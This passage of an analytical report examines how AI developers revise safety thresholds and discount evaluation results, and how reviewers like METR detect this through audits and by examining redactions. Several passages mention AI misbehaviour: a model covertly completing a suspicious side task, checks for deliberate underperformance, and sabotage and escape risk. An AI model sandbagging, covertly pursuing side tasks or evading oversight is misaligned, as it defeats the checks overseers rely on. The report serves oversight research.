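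Anthropic's check for actual misuse was less convincing. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

Staff left about 350 red-teaming transcripts unread, although Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got hired as a red-teamer. By the rule of three, finding nothing clearly wrong in 30 transcripts is consistent with a problem in up to about a tenth of the rest. Reading them all would have taken a few people perhaps a week.

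Anthropic also had a copy of its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal documents and messages. The review took 24 minutes, and the model noted its own conflict of interest. It found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it had lacked time to address two of them in more detail. A company's own model is not a disinterested reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could have asked for an outside review, had not done so by the time the report came out.

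One correction against a company's interest doesn't prove that the company is even-handed. Anthropic had already closed the gap by August, so it risked little more than embarrassment by raising an old rating, and in the same report it used its narrower new threshold for novel weapons. Still, a company determined to protect its conclusions would have fixed the classifiers and left February's rating alone.

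### Whether thresholds should bind

These criteria assume that a developer may sometimes loosen its own rules. Mowshowitz would allow this much less often than developers do. He wants them to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find rationalisations. He accepts that this would have real downsides, and that it would sometimes look foolish at the time.

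He would still let companies relax their thresholds on good evidence, because he argues that a company that can never relax a threshold can't risk setting a strict one. But he would have them require much more evidence than they do now, especially when a decision about a model is pending.

Developers reply that they knew too little when they set the early thresholds. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. Anthropic had expected that everyone would see the danger once a model reached a threshold, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of the safeguards it had linked to higher thresholds may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting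 a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have redefined those safeguards to make them easy to achieve, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

Another argument for milder commitments is that harsh ones can bias the judgment of whether a model has reached a threshold. If reaching the threshold would force a company to stop while its competitors carried on, everyone involved would have a strong reason to conclude that no model had reached it. A company with less to lose may be more honest. But an honest finding that a model is dangerous also achieves less under a milder commitment, because it protects people only if the company acts on it.

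Developers who guessed where to set a threshold have a good reason to revise it later, but some of those revisions should make it stricter. Most of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers might have deliberately started with strict thresholds, which would explain the pattern. But then they knew that some harmless models would cross them, so they can't treat the first one that does as a surprise.

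The timing of a change is easier to regulate than its content. A company could relax a threshold whenever it had good evidence, but apply the new threshold only to later models and give the promised response to any model that had already crossed the old one. A harmless model would sometimes spend a few months under unnecessary safeguards, but rewriting the rule would not help the model awaiting release. If the promised response turned out to be impossible or harmful, the company could ask an outside body to approve an exception. These terms make Mowshowitz's demand compatible with the developers' argument, because he mainly worries about changes made under pressure and they mainly worry about being stuck with old mistakes.

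### How the main cases compare

The table applies the seven criteria to well-documented cases. "Legitimate" means that the evidence supports the correction, whether or not the developer met every criterion.

| Case | Main criteria met | Main criteria missed or unclear | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's O-rings, 1981–86 | Tests and calculations behind the decisions | No precautions; did not reopen the calculation when it failed | Unjustified, though sincere |
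| Claude Opus 4, biology | Took precautions; published the scores | Left the determination open | No discounting |
| Opus 4.6, leaked BrowseComp answers | Found the leaks, measured their effect and accepted the retest | No outside judge | Legitimate |
| Opus 4.6, staff survey | Published the original answers; took precautions | Followed up only the high answers | Motivated discounting, though other evidence supported the verdict |
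| OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified | Engineers documented the faults | Audited only tasks that o3 found hard | Legitimate |
| Anthropic's research task suite | Published the scores; took precautions with Opus 4.6 | Did not carry the old line over to the new tests | Good reason for new tests, but not for dropping the warning |
| Gemini cyber alerts | Kept safeguards; wrote harder challenges | Did not say what result it would accept | Weakly justified |
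| Gemini 3 Pro, weapons alert | Had new evidence; kept safeguards | No verdict under the old framework | Unclear |
| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | Published the result under all three counting rules | No repaired test | Legitimate, because METR called none of the results robust |
| OpenAI's Astra, cyber | Took precautions first, then accepted the result | No flaw to correct | No discounting |
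| Anthropic's research threshold, 2026 | Published the new wording; METR reviewed the August verdict | No verdict under the old wording; left its doubt out of the public report | Partly justified |
| Mythos 5.2, novel weapons | Tested for the missing ability; restricted access | Did not say in advance what result would count | Plausible |
| Anthropic's February weapons rating | Found independent evidence; disclosed the old rating | No outside judge; read few red-teaming transcripts | Legitimate, and against its interests |

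## How outside reviewers detect reinterpretation

Outsiders can judge a correction only if they know the developer made one. A new test or a reworded threshold often looks like routine maintenance, and a warning can disappear unnoticed unless someone compares the new documents with the old ones. Anyone can make that comparison, but the rest of the review requires the developer's help, which gives the developer some control over what reviewers find.

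### The procedure

The steps below start with the ones that need the least access.

| Step | What the reviewer needs | Moves it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every version of the safety framework | Public or archived copies | Rewritten thresholds, weaker responses |
| List every test and warning line across system cards | Public system cards | Retired tests, moved lines |
| Compare public and private reports | The unredacted report | Doubts left out of the public version |
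| Ask for raw results and the date of each line | Logs, score files, dated internal documents | Lines set after the scores, one-sided checks |
| Rerun the tests | The test, and the model without its safeguards | Poor elicitation, corrections of the wrong size |
| Interview staff, including those who disagreed | Private conversations with people the reviewer chooses | Rereadings, overruled objections |

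Reviewers should save a copy of each framework when it comes out, because the developer may later replace the file. They should also compare the full texts rather than rely on the developer's list of changes. In Zhu's study of framework revisions, developers did not identify most of the material changes in their own accounts.

For system cards, a reviewer can make a grid with a row for each test and a column for each model. An invented developer's grid might look like this:

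| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting (line at 60) | 45, "rules out the ability" | 57, "below our line" | 68, "needs further study" | Not reported |
| Harder troubleshooting (no line) | – | – | – | 31, "well short of experts" |

Someone reading only Model D's card would see nothing odd. The grid shows that the old test disappeared one model after its threshold was crossed, and that no other test replaced it as a trigger for further study. An empty cell is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove reinterpretation, since the test may have broken. The grid should include the developer's conclusions as well as the test scores, because a developer can keep reporting a test after it has stopped acting on the result, as Anthropic did with some of its research tasks.

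When reviewers can ask for internal records, the most useful dates are when the threshold was first written down and when any snapshot of the model was first scored. If the score came first, staff could have chosen the threshold to fit it. A developer can also prove the order without revealing its plans to competitors in advance. It could publish a cryptographic hash of its test plan before testing and the plan itself afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code completely, so a matching hash would show that the plan had not been altered. The developer would have to reveal every plan it had registered this way, because otherwise it could register several and reveal only the most convenient.

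Raw results should come with a list of corrections. If corrections were equally likely to raise or lower a score, nine or more out of ten would lower it only about 1 percent of the time (11 in 1,024). But the two directions may not be equally likely, since leaked answers nearly always raise a score and correcting for them lowers it. Reviewers can learn more by asking how many low scores anyone checked.

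Rerunning a test is the most direct check on a disputed score, but outsiders can easily do it badly. A released model usually has safeguards that block dangerous questions. An outsider who ran a biology test on Claude Fable 5 at its launch, for example, would mostly have measured its safeguards. If a developer doesn't disclose a safeguard, the tester may not realise that the score is too low. Developers can also decline to provide a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

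Interviews can reveal a reinterpretation that the documents don't show, for instance if staff remember treating a doubling as "significant" a year earlier. Reviewers should choose the interviewees and speak to them directly. METR, by contrast, had only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five people who had given high answers about Opus 4.6.

### How METR rates a developer's argument

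METR has done more of this work in public than most reviewers. It makes three separate judgments about each major claim in a risk report. The first, adequacy of information, is whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. The second, analytical rigour, is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about how strong that reasoning is. The third is whether METR agrees with the claim, using any evidence it has.

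It is useful for reviewers to judge the rigour of a developer's argument separately from whether they agree with its conclusion, because a developer can discount a result for a bad reason and still be right about its model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR rated 15 claims and found significant problems with the rigour of eight, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 and was uncertain about the other. Its overall verdict, that the risk was very low but not negligible, does not show how often it found the supporting argument weak.

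Some of METR's objections in that review concern claims that no result could clearly contradict. Anthropic had not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would suggest that the model had dangerous goals, and it had made few predictions about which long tasks the model could do. A developer in that position can say that nearly any later result fits its claims, without seeming to change its mind.

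A weakness of METR's scale is that a problem counts as "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the developer's key conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have called some problems critical without outside evidence that the model was safe. The grade therefore depends partly on whether the conclusion is true for other reasons, and an argument that would have failed by itself can get the same grade, "significant", as one with a moderate gap.

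METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident that the risk of sabotage was low if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging a model before release won't have that evidence, so the developer's argument needs to be good enough without it.

Private access can change a reviewer's judgment in either direction. In one test, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR reasonably became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

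METR marks objections that it dropped or softened because of private information. Readers can't check that information, but they can at least see which objections it affected.

### Reviewing the original as well as the revision

A reviewer who helps a developer fix its report can accidentally hide what was wrong with it. In the pilot review of October 2025, Anthropic gave METR drafts of a report on sabotage by earlier models, and both the report and the review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). That probably improved the report, but anyone who reads only the final version won't see the problems Anthropic fixed after METR pointed them out.

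In 2026 METR began publishing a separate review of each version of a developer's report. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and recommends reading the review of the earlier one (METR, 2026). It did the same for the section on automated research. A developer can still improve its report, but the earlier review remains as a record of how the developer first interpreted its evidence.

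In summer 2025, METR tested GPT-5 before its release and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities were not misleading. METR also had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

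A checklist can cover things a tester can't observe, but METR has to trust the answers. The checklist helps against reinterpretation mainly because the developer commits to specific written statements. If one later turns out to be false, the developer can't easily claim to have meant something else.

### From a veto to disclosed redactions

Anthropic has given METR more access over time and given up some control over what METR publishes. The table compares three reviews.

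| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, spring 2026 | The report, survey questions, internal documents and written answers | Veto the whole review or redact it | Nothing |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the whole review or redact it | Nothing |
| Pace of research, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

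In spring, METR's nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check the text of METR's review, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic could also block its publication entirely, because the two were still trying out the process. METR wanted to limit Anthropic to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, which weakened the veto somewhat, since people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

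On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". Kanehiro Akinai (2026) wrote in a Japanese news report that six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, that they had company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

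The misalignment review came out five days later but followed the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing information. Anthropic redacted extensively. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The forecasts matter most for studying reinterpretation,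 because Anthropic relied partly on its expectations when it announced that it had met its research threshold.

Disclosed redactions are much better than a veto over publication because readers still learn METR's conclusion and where evidence is missing. But readers can't tell from METR's redacted assessment whether Anthropic reinterpreted its threshold. METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

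### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and repeated this to the UK Parliament a month later. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, had asked for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not provide the text or the omitted information, though it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

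The reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how Anthropic finds better training methods could help a competitor find them too, and a faster race would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism, and an outsider can't tell how much of the hidden material would have helped a competitor.

A reviewer with access to redacted text can check whether the redactions are justified, as METR did for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. For five redactions, METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether Anthropic had reasonably weighed that reason against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. It found the redactions broadly reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Redacted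 text had little influence on METR's conclusions in this case, though it had a great deal in November.

Confidential sharing is an obvious compromise. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on the same day that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the text were not reasons against showing it privately to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He is right that the two are different, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a committee of politicians would need technical advisers to understand much of the data. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in order to get the assessment at all, but suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

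### Reporting standards and audits

Outside reviewers would need fewer private documents if developers published more of the basic facts. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how well humans do, and how they interpret the result. A system card that met this standard would fill in most of the grid above. It would also make vague lines easier to spot, because the developer would have to specify what result would have changed its conclusion. None of the three developers that Reed and colleagues checked had specified such a result. STREAM makes an audit easier but doesn't replace one, because it can't show whether the reported facts are true.

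In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to check companies' safety and security claims, and would examine how a company makes decisions as well as its released models. Four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest involves time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a general baseline and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

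The levels are useful because some kinds of reinterpretation warrant more suspicion than others. A time-limited audit could find a threshold that a developer moved after seeing a score, if the records haven't been falsified, but it would probably miss a backdated memo. METR's autumn assessment lasted eleven weeks and covered much more than a single model, but METR still relied on the records and people that Anthropic made available. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the internal benchmarks on them.

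Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the discussion of auditing is premature. Companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her objection applies especially to reinterpretation. If a developer never committed to what a result would mean, the most an auditor can do is get the developer to commit in writing before the next test.

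*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to state what capability would make them pause development.

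Such scores measure how much room a framework leaves for reinterpretation, not whether the company has reinterpreted any results. A company could score well for setting a precise threshold, then explain away the result when a model first crosses it. Scoring each new version of the framework by the same criteria would be more informative, because a falling score shows that the company has loosened its commitments.

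California's SB 53 now makes it a little easier to compare versions of a framework, because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to justify material changes within 30 days.

### Dependence on the developer

Most of the stronger methods work only while the developer cooperates. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic was not suppressing an unwelcome finding. Still, a developer that can narrow a review while it is under way may be able to prevent unwelcome findings, and so have no need to redact them.

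METR disclosed the dropped check. It also disclosed that one of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make METR more credible, but they don't remove the pressure to soften criticism. A reviewer that expects to need the same company's permission next year has a reason to call a problem "significant" rather than "critical", even if nobody asks it to.

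### Why the most open developer looks worst

Most of the well-documented cases of reinterpretation, including the staff survey and the research threshold, come from Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic reinterprets results more than other developers do, because it also publishes more of the information people need to detect reinterpretation, such as the survey's original answers.

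A simple count of reinterpreted results can be misleading. Suppose one developer reinterprets 10 results and publishes enough for outsiders to find 8 of them. Another reinterprets 30 but publishes so little that outsiders find only 3. The first developer looks almost three times as bad, although the second reinterpreted three times as many results. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew they were finding 80 percent of cases at one company and 10 percent at the other, but they rarely know such rates.

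Reviewers can more easily check whether a developer published the threshold, the score and the reasoning connecting them for each determination it made. If a developer has made 20 determinations and published all three for only 2, the other 18 should count as unknown, not as free of reinterpretation. Critics could then fault a missing score as much as a badly explained one. At present, a developer that publishes less than Anthropic can avoid much of the criticism Anthropic gets.
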